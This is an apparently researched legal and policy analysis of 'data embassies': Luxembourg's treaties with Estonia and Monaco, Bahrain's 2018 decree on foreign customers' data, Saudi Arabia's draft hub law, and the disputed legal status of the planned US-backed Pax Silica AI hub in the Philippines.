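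| Notice to end the arrangement | None needed to break off relations | 24 months | 12 months |
| Disputes | Optional protocol | Three arbitrators | Joint commission, then three arbitrators |

Luxembourg promised Estonia that nobody would search Estonia's archives, and a tribunal would probably treat copying them over a network as a search. Luxembourg's agreement with Monaco removes this doubt by explicitly barring Luxembourg's officials from accessing the data or equipment remotely. Luxembourg must also treat Monaco's equipment in transit like a diplomatic bag, and must normally give six months' notice before it sells the premises or changes their manager.

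Monaco's agreement with Luxembourg allows Monaco's judicial authorities to enter the server room, a right that the Estonian agreement does not include. Luxembourg therefore seems to accept that another state's magistrates may do official work on its territory, although Monaco's agreement does not specify what they may do there.

Some differences are unfavourable to Monaco. Its notice period is half as long as Estonia's, and its equipment is immune only from execution, meaning seizure to satisfy a judgment, while Estonia's is immune from all legal process. The narrower immunity probably matters little in practice, because a separate article also protects Monaco's equipment from search and requisition. If one side ignores an arbitral award, the other may take measures up to suspending the agreement. Suspension would be of little use to Monaco, because it would suspend the protection of Monaco's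 own data.

### Other states and private owners

Luxembourg's promises bind only Luxembourg, so a court in Paris or Washington has no duty under either agreement. The Vienna Convention requires third states to protect a mission's official correspondence in transit, but traffic between a ministry in Tallinn and its servers is not obviously a mission's correspondence, and only Luxembourg has agreed to treat it that way. Rachovitsa's *Designing the Technological and Legal Fabric of Digital Sovereignty*, summarised on Legal Theory Blog, examines what third states may owe the Estonian site under diplomatic law, the law of war and the principle of sovereignty.

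Without a treaty, the guest state has to rely on state immunity, which usually has an exception for commercial dealings. The 2004 United Nations convention on state immunity, which only a minority of states have joined, generally allows a state's property to be seized after judgment only if it is in commercial use. It does not count a state's archives as commercial unless they are for sale. A government's own servers holding its land register should therefore be safe from creditors. If the government sold computing time on the same machines, a creditor could argue for seizing them.

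State immunity is less help than inviolability against a police raid. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) explains that immunity applies only where there is a link to legal proceedings, while inviolability applies without one. Inviolability also obliges the host state to protect the site, whereas immunity only obliges it not to interfere. If Luxembourg's guards let a thief in, Estonia could complain under Article 4 of its agreement with Luxembourg, but a state with only immunity would have no such complaint.

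The Estonian agreement protects equipment "owned by the Republic of Estonia", which seems to exclude a server leased from a supplier and kept in the same room. Estonia could reply that Article 5 treats whatever it installs as Estonian assets, but the two clauses do not fit together well, and a government that leases its hardware should ask for clearer wording. A private company that rents the hall next door gets none of this protection, because its files are not state archives and it has no state immunity.

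However, an owner does not have to be a state to get a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross began in 1863 as a private association under Swiss law, and more than 110 states now grant it privileges like those of an intergovernmental organisation. Its agreement with Luxembourg came into force in September 2023. According to Raab-Gray and Marelli, who both work for the organisation, the agreement borrows definitions from the Estonian text but also covers space the organisation rents from a commercial provider. Luxembourg was thus willing to extend inviolability to a room in a private company's building. It did so for a humanitarian body with a mandate from states, and an AI company could not make the same case. A host state that wants to protect such a company would need another basis, such as a national law or a treaty with the company's home state.

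### An untested promise

No court or tribunal seems to have interpreted either agreement, and no dispute under them appears to have become public. It is therefore unclear how wide the emergency exception is, or whether leased equipment counts as Estonia's.

Denza describes a high degree of compliance with the Vienna Convention's protections for real embassies, even when compliance was painful. After someone inside the Libyan mission in London shot and killed a policewoman in the 1980s, Britain broke off relations but let everyone in the building leave the country under diplomatic immunity. The main exception is Iran, whose revolutionary government acquiesced when militants held hostages in the American embassy in Tehran for more than a year. The United States won its case at the International Court of Justice, and the ruling helped it keep international support, but a deal brokered by Algeria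 freed the hostages. An arbitral award for Estonia might also come too late, because it could not make copied data secret again.

Denza attributes much of states' compliance with diplomatic law to reciprocity. Every state has diplomats abroad who are "in a sense hostages" for its good behaviour at home. The Estonian agreement lacks this reciprocity, because Luxembourg gets no server room in Estonia in return. Luxembourg mainly risks its reputation. Its government wants the country to be a centre of digital trust, and the European Commission also keeps a data centre there. A raid on the Estonian room would alarm other tenants. This probably gives Luxembourg a strong incentive to comply, but a host with a less valuable reputation would have a weaker one.

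### How far the model can stretch

Rachovitsa makes the most ambitious case for the treaty model. She argues that a well-designed treaty and suitable technology together let a state exercise digital sovereignty abroad, though lawyers and policymakers tend to assume it can do so only on its own territory. She also argues that the arrangement, which first looked like an "oddity", is gaining ground. Her abstract mentions legal concerns about putting the model into practice. The Tony Blair Institute would also extend the model beyond backup.

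Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* summarises Jovan Kurbalija's argument that "digital embassy" is a misnomer because a protected data vault is not an embassy. The name matters in practice if it leads a government to assume protections it has not negotiated. CircleID's *Digital Embassies* also warns against applying the term to every offshore backup.

It is also unclear whether diplomatic law could protect private data. India may want to host data for any foreign entity, including commercial and personal data, and Law School Policy Review (2024) questions what basis such a scheme would have in diplomatic law. The doubt seems well founded. Diplomatic privileges exist so that a state's representatives can do their work, which is a fairly natural reason to protect a state's own registers but not a retailer's customer list.

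Nighat, who accuses newer schemes of "sovereignty washing", thinks the Estonian model depended on Luxembourg's stability and on the European Union law that binds both countries. Monaco is a partial counterexample, because it is not an EU member and its agreement relies on general principles of international law without mentioning EU law. But Monaco also chose Luxembourg as its host. The agreements with Estonia, Monaco and the Red Cross show that Luxembourg can repeat the arrangement with different partners, but they are weak evidence about what a less stable host would do under pressure.

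Sanctions could cause problems even if the host state is reliable. The Baker Botts lawyers give the example of a data embassy kept abroad by a country under a comprehensive US trade embargo. A company subject to US jurisdiction could break the embargo by sending data or providing services to the site, perhaps without realising whose it was, and the treaty with the host state would not be a defence.

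The embassy model is hardest to apply to large AI clusters. Estonia owns the machines in its server room, uses them for its own records and needs only part of a building. An AI cluster can fill a whole campus, and a private company often owns the chips and sells computing time to many customers. A government could buy the machines and ask for Estonia's terms. If it rents capacity from a company instead, the treaty would have to cover the company's property, which neither Estonia's agreement nor Monaco's clearly does.

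## Can a host state promise that foreign law will apply?

A host state can give up some of its authority over a server room without signing a treaty by changing its own law, which its police and courts must then follow. Such a statute is much stronger than a choice-of-law clause, and it can cover private companies, which the Estonian treaty leaves out.

A host state can pass a statute that exempts the stored data from its law and courts. The statute can also instruct the host's authorities to carry out foreign courts' orders, which gives foreign states in advance the consent they need for enforcement abroad. The World Economic Forum calls this a "host-statute designation" and expects it to be quicker than a treaty. Bahrain passed such a law in 2018, and Saudi Arabia published a broader draft in 2025.

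### Bahrain's law on foreign customers' data

Section 3 of Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018) puts a foreign customer's content under the law of the state where the customer is domiciled or established, and under the "exclusive jurisdiction" of that state's courts and authorities. The quotation is from the Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's English translation, but only the Arabic text is official. If an Italian company keeps its payroll in a Bahraini data centre, an Italian judge can order its disclosure, but a Bahraini judge can do so only to enforce an Italian order.

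The customer must be a company, ministry or other entity from a foreign state. The customer's content includes the software, data, text, audio, video and images that it or its users transfer to the provider, and the "computational results" it gets from the service. This wording probably covers the weights of an AI model, whether the customer uploads them or trains the model in Bahrain.

The decree does not ban entry to the building, give the servers immunity, protect the provider's staff or promise anything about electricity. Bahraini police investigating the cloud provider itself could presumably still search the site and remove machines, and the decree has no procedure for keeping customers' files out of the evidence.

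If an Italian court orders a provider in Bahrain to hand over an Italian company's files, the provider must inform Bahrain's Attorney General in writing as soon as practicable and enclose a copy of the order. If the provider refuses, the Italian authorities can ask Bahrain for help. A Bahraini judge or the Attorney General must then order enforcement, provided that the Italian order is final and cannot be appealed. Bahrain would therefore learn of every Italian order that reaches a provider there, which is a problem if the investigation is secret. Italy might also get no help with an urgent order to preserve evidence, because the company could still appeal.

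The customer is protected from Bahrain but not from its own government. Section 3 has no exception for foreign orders used to punish dissent. A newspaper whose government wants the names of its sources would be safer keeping its data in a country that can refuse to help.

The law applies only to the states and data centres that Bahrain's Council of Ministers designates in a published regulation. In March 2020, lawyers at Al Tamimi & Company, a Middle Eastern law firm, noted that the council had designated none, although Amazon had opened three data centres in the country the year before.

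Bahrain has since announced several grants of what it calls data sovereignty. The World Economic Forum cites a 2022 grant to Switzerland. Italy received one in January 2025, during Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's visit, according to *Italian Republic Granted Sovereignty Over Data in Bahrain-based Cloud Computing Centers* (2025), from Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA). Bahrain announced a grant to Malaysia in May 2025, according to Trade Arabia's *Malaysia granted sovereignty over Bahrain cloud subscriber data*, and one to Bermuda in February 2026, according to iGA's *Granting Bermuda Data Sovereignty over its Data in Bahrain's Cloud Computing Centers* (2026). Cyprus has a memorandum of understanding to the same effect, according to iGA's *Bahrain and Cyprus sign data sovereignty initiative*.

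The decree requires a regulation, and an announcement during a state visit is not one, so a company should check the official gazette before relying on the announcement. Arab News' *Bahrain still the only country with a 'Data Embassy' law* illustrates the law with a German company's data, but the example works only if Bahrain has designated Germany. It is also unclear whether anyone has used the grants. No government or company seems to have announced that it keeps data in Bahrain under the 2018 law.

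The grant to Bermuda may be more useful than the island's size suggests. Under the decree, the law that applies depends on where the customer is established, and many multinational groups have subsidiaries in Bermuda. Such a group could bring its files under Bermudian law by signing its cloud contract through the subsidiary, which the decree does not forbid.

### Saudi Arabia's three hubs

Saudi Arabia's Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments for a month. In its notice, CST (2025) offered one model to foreign governments and two to large AI and cloud companies with customers around the world. The draft regulates data centres, not AI systems. The technology lawyer O'Connell (2025) points out in *KSA* that "AI" appears only in the title. A hub is a whole data centre or a physically separate part of one.

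A *Private Hub* is the closest of the three models to Estonia's server room. A guest state would run it solely for its own use, under its own law and a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* quotes the promise of "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack". The bilateral agreement would determine their scope. Immunity for staff would go further than the Estonian treaty, which gives them none.

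Saudi officers could enter a Private Hub only to deal with critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency, according to O'Connell. Governments usually decide for themselves whether there is a national emergency, so a guest state would want the agreement to define the term.

Saudi Arabia would also commit to protecting the hub's connectivity and resources. For a state with a large AI cluster, this may matter more than any immunity. However, Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) lists a condition that the hub must not compromise the kingdom's infrastructure or digital goals. In a power shortage, Saudi officials could argue that a hub drawing hundreds of megawatts was compromising the kingdom's infrastructure.

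In an *Extended Hub*, a company would host its own systems or those of its subscribers. Saudi Arabia would need separate agreements with the company and a guest state, which would have to guarantee that the company obeyed the relevant laws and followed good practice in security and data protection. A government might hesitate to give such a guarantee for a company it does not control.

Accounts differ on which law would apply in an Extended Hub. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* and most other accounts, the guest state's law would govern it. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, instead says the operator must comply with Saudi law while the guest state oversees its own rules for the data. Al Tamimi & Company report that an operator remains under Saudi law for what it does outside the hub, unless it has an exemption, which could reconcile the two views. An American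 company's servers in the hub might then be under American law while its sales office in Riyadh was under Saudi law, and Saudi authorities could still put pressure on the company through that office.

The company's immunity is uncertain too. Al Tamimi & Company reads the draft as extending the Private Hub rules to Extended Hubs unless the parties agree otherwise, but CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on privileges much less clear for Extended Hubs. A company planning to install expensive chips would need its immunity settled in writing.

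A *Virtual Hub* is close to Bahrain's model. A provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia would run it with official approval, and each customer's content would be subject to the law of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. That state would need Saudi approval but not necessarily a bilateral agreement, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The foreign state's courts and authorities could order the disclosure or preservation of the content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders.

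The draft adds an exception that Bahrain's decree does not have. Saudi authorities could "take action" if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content "could constitute" a harmful act against the kingdom "or any other state", or interference in another state's internal affairs. The exception would let them act against a provider that hosted software for a cyberattack, a power most governments would want. But it might also apply to a foreign human-rights organisation that stored interviews with dissidents, because the authorities would need only a reasonable belief that harm was possible. If anyone could bring a case, a Saudi court would presumably decide whether the belief was reasonable.

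| | Private Hub (draft) | Extended Hub (draft) | Virtual Hub (draft) | Bahrain, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Guest state | Approved company | Approved Saudi-incorporated provider | Cloud provider with a designated data centre |
| What the host must do first | Sign a bilateral agreement | Sign agreements with the guest state and the company | Approve the provider and the foreign state | Designate the state and the data centre |
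| Law governing the data | Guest state's | Guest state's, on most accounts | Customer's own state's | Customer's own state's |
| Who may order disclosure | A matter for the bilateral agreement | A matter for the agreements | Customer's own state | Customer's own state |
| Immunity | Staff, premises, communications, data and equipment | Unclear | None | None |
| When the host may intervene | Fire, national emergency | Probably as for a Private Hub | Possible harm to any state, or interference in its affairs | No specific power over content |
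| Time to retrieve data after termination | Set by the agreement | Set by the agreement | 120 days, or longer if the notice allows | 120 days |

### Ending a hub and getting the data out

The Saudi Council of Ministers, or someone it appoints, could end any hub arrangement to protect the kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty. It could also do so if Saudi Arabia no longer had diplomatic relations with the guest state. An embassy's premises and archives stay protected after relations end, but a guest state might then have to leave its hub.

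The accounts differ on how long a guest state would have to retrieve its data. Pinsent Masons describe a general period of 120 days, which the termination notice could lengthen, and EnterpriseAM also reports 120 days. Al Tamimi & Company, who go through the draft article by article, say this period applies only to Virtual Hubs and that the bilateral agreement governs the other hubs. Reed Smith also distinguish between types of hub, so Al Tamimi & Company's reading is probably correct. A guest state should therefore negotiate its own period, and could ask for one closer to the 24 months' notice that Estonia has.

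A government could move its registers in 120 days. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry about 13 petabytes in that time, far more than a land or population register needs. Moving a large AI cluster's work that quickly would be much harder, because the customer would have to find another site with enough chips and power.

### Has Saudi Arabia enacted the draft?

Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the law by early December 2026. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* states that it is not in force, and Nighat still described it as a draft on 27 August 2026. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists nine new Saudi policies, guides and drafts on AI and data up to July 2026. The law is not among them, but a list of new measures could easily omit a draft from the year before.

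If enacted, the Saudi hub law would take effect 60 days after its publication in the official gazette. Until then, a foreign government can negotiate a treaty with Saudi Arabia, as Estonia did with Luxembourg, but a company has no such law to rely on.

### Agreements and talks in the UAE, India and Singapore

In the United Arab Emirates, the offer of foreign legal protection comes partly from G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that presented a framework called Digital Embassies in January 2026. Under the framework, agreements between governments would provide the legal protection, and a system called Greenshield would be the technical layer.

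Like a private landlord, G42 cannot promise that the police will stay away, so a customer that buys Greenshield before its own government has an agreement with the UAE remains subject to UAE law. An agreement without adequate technology would forbid the host state to look at the data but would not physically prevent anyone from doing so.

Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* reports that the UAE had made bilateral data-embassy agreements with France and Italy by May 2025. The article doesn't give their terms, so it is unclear whether they make a site inviolable or only commit the governments to work towards that. The World Economic Forum's paper of May 2026 discusses the Luxembourg treaties, Bahrain's law and the Saudi draft as its models of digital embassies, but it doesn't discuss any agreement with the UAE. This omission may mean that the UAE's agreements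 are still at an early stage, since G42's chief strategy officer contributed to the paper, but the evidence is weak.

India has explored storing data in the UAE, and Singapore has considered a presence in GIFT City, a financial district in the Indian state of Gujarat. Nighat mentions both sets of talks but no signed agreement. If both succeeded, India would be a guest state in the UAE and a host state to Singapore. It would then have more reason than Luxembourg to protect its guest's data, since any breach would weaken its own case for good treatment in the UAE.

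### Could the host state take the promise back?

A state can amend the statutes it passes. Stephen Beard, who arranges property deals for Knight Frank in Dubai, told Computer Weekly that the Saudi law was "optically a fantastic move", but asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" He thinks developers will want a higher return to make up for the risk.

Bahrain and Saudi Arabia could each withdraw protection from a particular country without repealing anything. Bahrain's Council of Ministers can exclude a foreign state or a data centre by regulation, and the decree does not require it to give a reason. The Saudi Council of Ministers would need a reason, but "national security" and "sovereignty" are broad terms and the Council itself would apply them. The Saudi draft also provides that nothing in it prejudices the kingdom's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty.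 A Saudi court could rely on that clause to interpret any of the hub privileges narrowly.

A state can still change its law after signing a treaty, but the change then breaches an obligation to another state. Under the law of treaties, a state cannot excuse the breach by citing its own legislation. Guest states with Private or Extended Hubs would have this protection through their bilateral agreements, whereas customers of Virtual Hubs might have only the statute. Section 5 of Bahrain's decree preserves any further protection that an international agreement gives, so Italy, for example, could ask Bahrain to turn its grant into a treaty with a fixed notice period and arbitration.

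But a treaty adds little protection if it repeats the statute's exceptions. If a bilateral agreement allowed Saudi Arabia to terminate whenever its Council of Ministers saw a threat to national security, the kingdom could close the hub without breaching the agreement. The guest state would be better protected by a short list of grounds for termination and an arbitrator who could review them.

A state without a treaty might argue that Bahrain's public grant is binding in itself. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that a public declaration can bind a state if the state intends to be bound. Bahrain could answer that the decree behind its grants expressly allows it to withdraw them. The other state's argument would therefore probably secure the 120 days and little more.

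A company may have a further claim if the host state breaks its promise, for instance under its contract, depending on the remedies available to it. A customer relying on Bahrain's statute alone should plan on having about four months to leave.

### Will other states accept the arrangement?

A host state can agree that foreign law governs data on its soil, but it cannot decide how the foreign state will treat that data. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, hopes that a Saudi hub could let EU law on data protection and AI apply there "without any complex implementation procedure". However, EU law restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area. A Saudi statute cannot remove that restriction, though it might help persuade European regulators that the data would be safe.

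CMS similarly suggest that hubs could help companies comply with *data localisation* rules, which require certain data to stay in a particular country. This depends on how the rule is worded. Al Tamimi & Company's article on Bahrain cites a 2019 UAE law that generally forbids keeping data on UAE health services abroad. A Dubai hospital could not comply by storing patient records in Bahrain, even under UAE law, because the rule concerns where the records are. It would need an exemption from the UAE authorities.

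Data also has to travel to the hub. Amrik Sangha, a consultant at the law firm Gateley in Dubai, told Computer Weekly that Saudi Arabia still had to deal with private fibre-optic lines that would carry foreign data "without monitoring". A Private Hub's immunity covers communications, but a Virtual Hub has no such immunity, so its customers would have to find out what Saudi telecommunications law lets the authorities intercept.

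Bahrain's statute, like Luxembourg's treaties, binds only the host state. Italy's "exclusive" jurisdiction in Bahrain would therefore not stop an American court from giving orders to an American cloud provider.

### The charge of sovereignty washing

Nighat accuses data embassies of "sovereignty washing", arguing that they give governments the appearance of control without the substance. Nighat argues that a data embassy fails if the treaty, the stability of the host state or the goodwill of the companies that run the infrastructure fails. The article takes the term "sovereignty-as-a-service" from the researchers Grohmann and Costa Barbosa, who use it for technology companies that repackage sovereignty as a product. Nighat fears that data embassies will work just well enough for governments to stop asking who controls the chips and the cloud software.

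Nighat also doubts that many countries in the Global South could copy Estonia, which spent decades building digital government before it moved its registers abroad. This is a good argument about live government services, which need working digital systems at home, but it is less convincing for backups. A government with modest systems can still keep an encrypted copy of its land register somewhere safe.

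The Gulf hosts do not seem to have answered the charge directly. At Davos, Bahrain's finance minister, Sheikh Salman bin Khalifa Al-Khalifa, described his country's law as part of its groundwork for technology start-ups, along with investment in education and infrastructure. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model* defends the Saudi approach by pointing to Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, and argues that sovereignty in AI means running critical systems at home, free of external algorithms and accountable to national shareholders.

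That defence does little to help a guest state. If sovereignty requires a country to own and run its AI systems at home, then a government that moves them to Riyadh has given up some sovereignty. Humain is working with the American chipmaker Nvidia on a 500-megawatt site, EnterpriseAM reports, so even the host state depends on a foreign supplier.

The hosts could argue more modestly that their laws deal with one particular risk. A company that stores data abroad normally has to worry about the host state's courts, and Bahrain's decree removes most of that worry while it applies. Bahrain's publicity promises more. According to Trade Arabia, Malaysia was to have "full sovereignty" over its subscribers' data, yet Bahrain keeps its authority over the building and the machines and can withdraw the grant on 120 days' notice. Nighat's criticism is fair when applied to such publicity, but a Malaysian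 bank that has already decided to store data in the Gulf would still be better off with the decree than without it.

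## Whose law would govern the planned US-backed AI hub in the Philippines?

Bahrain and Saudi Arabia offered foreign law to attract customers, but in the Philippines the United States reportedly asked for it, and the Philippine government says it refused. The planned project is an industrial hub that may include data centres. It would occupy 4,000 acres (about 1,620 hectares) of New Clark City in Tarlac province, north of Manila and near the former US air base at Clark. Construction has not begun, and the two governments have not yet signed the agreement that would set the hub's terms.

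### The announcement

On 16 April 2026 the Philippines became the 13th country to join Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical minerals. The initiative had 26 signatories by late October, according to IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026). The Philippines also agreed to host its first physical site, which American officials call an Economic Security Zone. The Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), a state-owned company that develops former military land, is in charge on the Philippine side.

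Pax Silica covers computing and data infrastructure as well as mines and factories (Interaksyon, *Philippines, US to build industrial hub for supply-chain security*, 2026). But officials have described the New Clark City hub inconsistently. In November, Senator Bam Aquino complained that they had first spoken of data centres and later of a manufacturing hub (Oliquino, *BCDA Faces Scrutiny Over Lack of Funding for Pax Silica Relocation*, 2026). In May, technology analyst Jeffrey Bean noted that no company had publicly committed to investing (ORF America, *Bean on U.S. plans to build Pax Silica AI hub*, 2026).

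### What did Washington ask for?

The dispute began with a Wall Street Journal report in April, which Slashdot's *US To Create High-Tech Manufacturing Zone In Philippines* quotes. According to the report, the hub would have diplomatic immunity like an American embassy and operate under "U.S. common law", the first such arrangement in the world. The United States would occupy the land rent-free and administer it as a special economic zone.

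The phrase "US common law" is vague. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1938 that there is no general federal common law, so contract and property disputes mostly fall under the law of a particular state, such as New York. American criminal law is mainly set by statute. An agreement would have to specify which rules applied, which courts would hear cases and who would make arrests.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, visited the site on 18 May. BCDA's president, Joshua Bingcang, told reporters that day, "That's their request, but we did not agree to that." He said the hub would be a regular business development contract under Philippine law and that the Department of Justice had validated that framework, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH rejects US bid for diplomatic immunity, American law coverage*.

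Helberg treated the question as open, saying that the two governments had two years to negotiate and that one possible way to protect investors was to designate the hub as diplomatic property, according to Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026). Podcast Digest's *Pax Silica*, a machine-written summary of a podcast interview with him, describes a similar plan in which the State Department would first hold the land as it holds embassy property, then negotiate long-term tax and investment terms.

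Helberg has since called reports of an immunity request "patently untrue", according to Heydarian in *Philippines’ bet on shaky investment pledges from the US risks China’s ire*. Munoz writes in *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the economic anchor of the US-Philippine alliance* that Helberg said the reports took matters out of context.

These statements may be compatible, because the request Helberg denied concerned immunity for American personnel, while the idea Manila Bulletin attributes to him concerned the status of the property. A state can protect a building without protecting the people who work there, as Luxembourg did for Estonia. Bingcang's account and Helberg's reported remarks at the site make it likely that Washington sought some special status for the hub, but the exact terms of that status remain unclear.

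### What Philippine law allows

One of the two statutes that Bingcang said would govern the hub is the BCDA law, Republic Act 7227 of 1992, which created his agency to turn former bases to civilian use. It lets BCDA, a state company, develop land and make contracts, but not suspend the criminal law or keep the police out. Bingcang warned that exceeding the agency's mandate would be illegal and could stop the project before groundbreaking.

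That limits BCDA more than the Philippines. Congress could pass a statute that applied foreign law to stored data, as Bahrain did. The president could negotiate a treaty that made the site inviolable, but the constitution requires two-thirds of all senators to approve it. Munoz thinks Bingcang ruled out immunity partly to keep Congress out. The existing law on embassies would not cover the site, since a chip-packaging plant or a commercial data centre is not used for diplomatic work.

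The Philippine constitution reserves land ownership for Filipinos and companies that are at least 60 per cent Filipino-owned, so a wholly American company has to lease. The Investors' Lease Act of 1993 originally limited foreign investors' leases to 50 years, with one renewal of 25 years. An amendment in 2025 raised the limit to 99 years.

The Investors' Lease Act covers private land, while the hub would stand on land that a state agency controls. This could matter because the constitution lets a private corporation lease land of the public domain for only 25 years, renewable for another 25, and limits it to 1,000 hectares. The planned hub is larger than that, and a 99-year lease would be almost twice the 50-year maximum. BCDA presumably regards the site as its own property and not part of the public domain, since it relies on the act. A tenant about to spend billions would want a firm legal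 opinion or a court ruling on this point.

The 1993 act also ends a lease automatically if the investor withdraws the approved investment or uses the land for an unauthorised purpose. A company that leased a plot for a battery factory but used it for AI servers could therefore lose its lease, unless the contract defined the permitted uses broadly.

Local land claims are another limit. Farmers and Aeta communities, who are indigenous to the area, oppose the hub. A 1997 Philippine law requires the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous people for projects in their ancestral domains. If BCDA signed a lease before settling such claims, the tenant could face litigation over the land.

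### Would the hub be a foreign military facility?

The Philippine constitution of 1987 bans "foreign military bases, troops, or facilities" except under a treaty that the Senate has approved and the other state recognises as a treaty. Congress may also require a referendum. In 1991 the Senate rejected a treaty that would have extended the US lease of the Subic Bay naval base, and the last US forces left the following year. If the ban covered the New Clark City hub, a contract with BCDA would not be enough to authorise it.

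Opponents see the hub as part of the American war industry. *Luzon Economic Corridor and Pax Silica* (Padilla, 2026) argues that defence-industrial cooperation would tie the Philippines more tightly to American military supply chains without guaranteeing technology transfer. Some supporters also describe the project in military terms. Washington calls it a "forward-deployed industrial base", and the Philippine envoy to the United States has promoted its defence benefits, according to *Pax Silica in New Clark City Could Create 300,000 Jobs for Filipinos* (Oliquino, 2026).

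On the other side, private companies would build and run the hub, and none of the terms made public so far would station American troops there. A factory does not become a military facility just because an army buys its products. If it did, the ban could cover ordinary electronics exporters whose chips end up in weapons.

A data centre could be a harder case, because "facility" would be a natural word for a hall that the Pentagon rented for military systems and ran with its own staff. In 2016 the Philippine Supreme Court upheld an agreement that lets American forces use sites on Philippine bases. The Senate had not voted on the agreement, but the court found that it implemented treaties the Senate had already approved. Lawyers for a military data hall could try the same argument, but it would fit badly with BCDA's description of the hub as an ordinary business project. The ban probably doesn't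 prevent civilian factories or commercial cloud services.

### Tenant, rent and construction

It is still unsettled who the tenant would be. In June, Bingcang said Manila was considering a lease of up to 99 years to the United States and hoped to sign an initial agreement with the State Department by the end of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *US-Philippines AI hub could draw $10bn, with a 99-year lease*). Bingcang had earlier described a public-private partnership (Daily Tribune, 2026).

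The State Department could lease the whole site and sublet plots to companies, which would let it decide who came in. The April report suggests this arrangement, since it describes companies competing for places and the US administration favouring bids that move mineral processing away from Chinese suppliers. Alternatively, the State Department could sign only a general framework, and each company could lease its plot from BCDA. The second arrangement fits the Investors' Lease Act better, because the act is for investors and the April report says the money must come from the private sector, not the US government.

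A State Department lease would not bring full state immunity. In 1990 the Philippine Supreme Court held that the United States could not claim immunity from a suit over barbershop concessions at Clark Air Base, then an American base, because the concessions were commercial. Subletting factory plots and server halls also looks commercial.

Accounts of the lease terms differ. The April report describes a two-year lease, renewable for 99 years, while Philippine officials describe a two-year grace period on rent, which they count as a contribution in kind. BCDA would separately set annual rates from the third year, according to The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*. Since the framework is unsigned, it is unclear whether the United States already has any right to occupy the land.

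BCDA aims to break ground by the end of 2028 and expects full development to take 30 years from then (Desiderio, 2026, *BCDA sets 30-year development plan for Pax Silica AI hub*). If the two-year rent-free period began in spring 2026, it would end before construction started. A tenant that built first and agreed the rent later would have little bargaining power. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s term ends in June 2028, so his successor could inherit the negotiations.

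The Philippine government would provide the land but no money for construction. Bingcang told senators in August that private investors would pay for the facilities and that some would invest in power and water, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation* (2026).

### From the Senate hearing to Trump's visit

At that hearing, on 14 August, officials acknowledged that foreign investors had not yet submitted a development plan and that consultations with affected communities were incomplete. On 8 September the Senate turned itself into a committee of the whole, in which every senator takes part, to examine the project. Senate President Sherwin Gatchalian said constituents had many misgivings (Clores, 2026, *Senate committee of the whole set to tackle Pax Silica project*).

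The government kept negotiating. A week later, Trade Undersecretary Ceferino Rodolfo said he was still optimistic about a framework agreement with a US government agency (Desiderio, 2026, *BCDA to ink Pax Silica AI framework with US*). On 4 November, the presidential palace said it was waiting for an American response.

President Donald Trump's mid-November visit to Manila looked like an occasion to sign. Human Rights Watch estimated that about 6,000 people demonstrated beforehand and counted at least 245 detentions, while a Manila police spokesman defended nine arrests made as protesters tried to march on the summit venue. The American ambassador, Lee Lipton, then told reporters, "There'll be no signing", and Marcos said that Pax Silica was not on the agenda, according to Docot (2026), in *Marcos*.

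Marcos had still not signed by 25 November, when senators questioned BCDA's budget, and he appears not to have done so by early December. BCDA plans to start relocating residents in 2027 but has no dedicated money for it. Its 322 million pesos for assistance must cover people affected by all its projects. It estimated that 198 families would be affected, down from 400 at an earlier hearing, while other reports put the number at 1,000. Senator Imee Marcos, the president's sister, said residents had already received eviction notices and waivers. BCDA denied forcing anyone to sign and promised not to displace anyone until it had secured the funds.

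BCDA could normally sign a regular business contract itself, so the president's role casts some doubt on the claim that this is one. A framework between the two governments might be an executive agreement, which does not need the Senate's approval but cannot override Philippine statutes. If the framework granted immunity from local law, senators would have good grounds to demand a vote.

### Arguments for and against the hub

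*President Marcos defends Pax Silica amid concerns* (Servallos, Macababbad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marcos maintains Filipinos stand to benefit. Bingcang expects about $10 billion of initial investment, and Clores puts the initiative at $40 billion to $70 billion. The country already assembles, tests and packages semiconductors, and Munoz, a Philippine Army officer, hopes the hub will help it move into better-paid work such as chip design.

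The promise of jobs is less convincing. The envoy spoke of up to 300,000 jobs by 2027, a year before the target for groundbreaking. Helberg has also said the factories would be highly automated and run around the clock. Data centres employ few people once built.

A better argument for stronger legal protection is that a data centre or factory takes years to pay for itself. Helberg wants investments to "outlive administrations in both of our countries". A Philippine president serves a single six-year term, and the next one may see the hub differently. An editorial in Manila Bulletin (2026) called the American demands extreme but said they showed how much the country still had to do to attract leading technology companies. But investors could get much of the legal certainty they want without American jurisdiction, through clear contracts, prompt permits and reliable arbitration.

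Critics on the left object to the reported terms and to the project itself. *Washington’s Pax Silica and the return of extraterritoriality in the Philippines* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, argues that the zone would effectively be American soil. That goes further than even the reported request, since an embassy stands on the host state's territory. But the comparison with older extraterritorial regimes, under which foreigners in countries such as China answered to their own consuls and courts, is fair.

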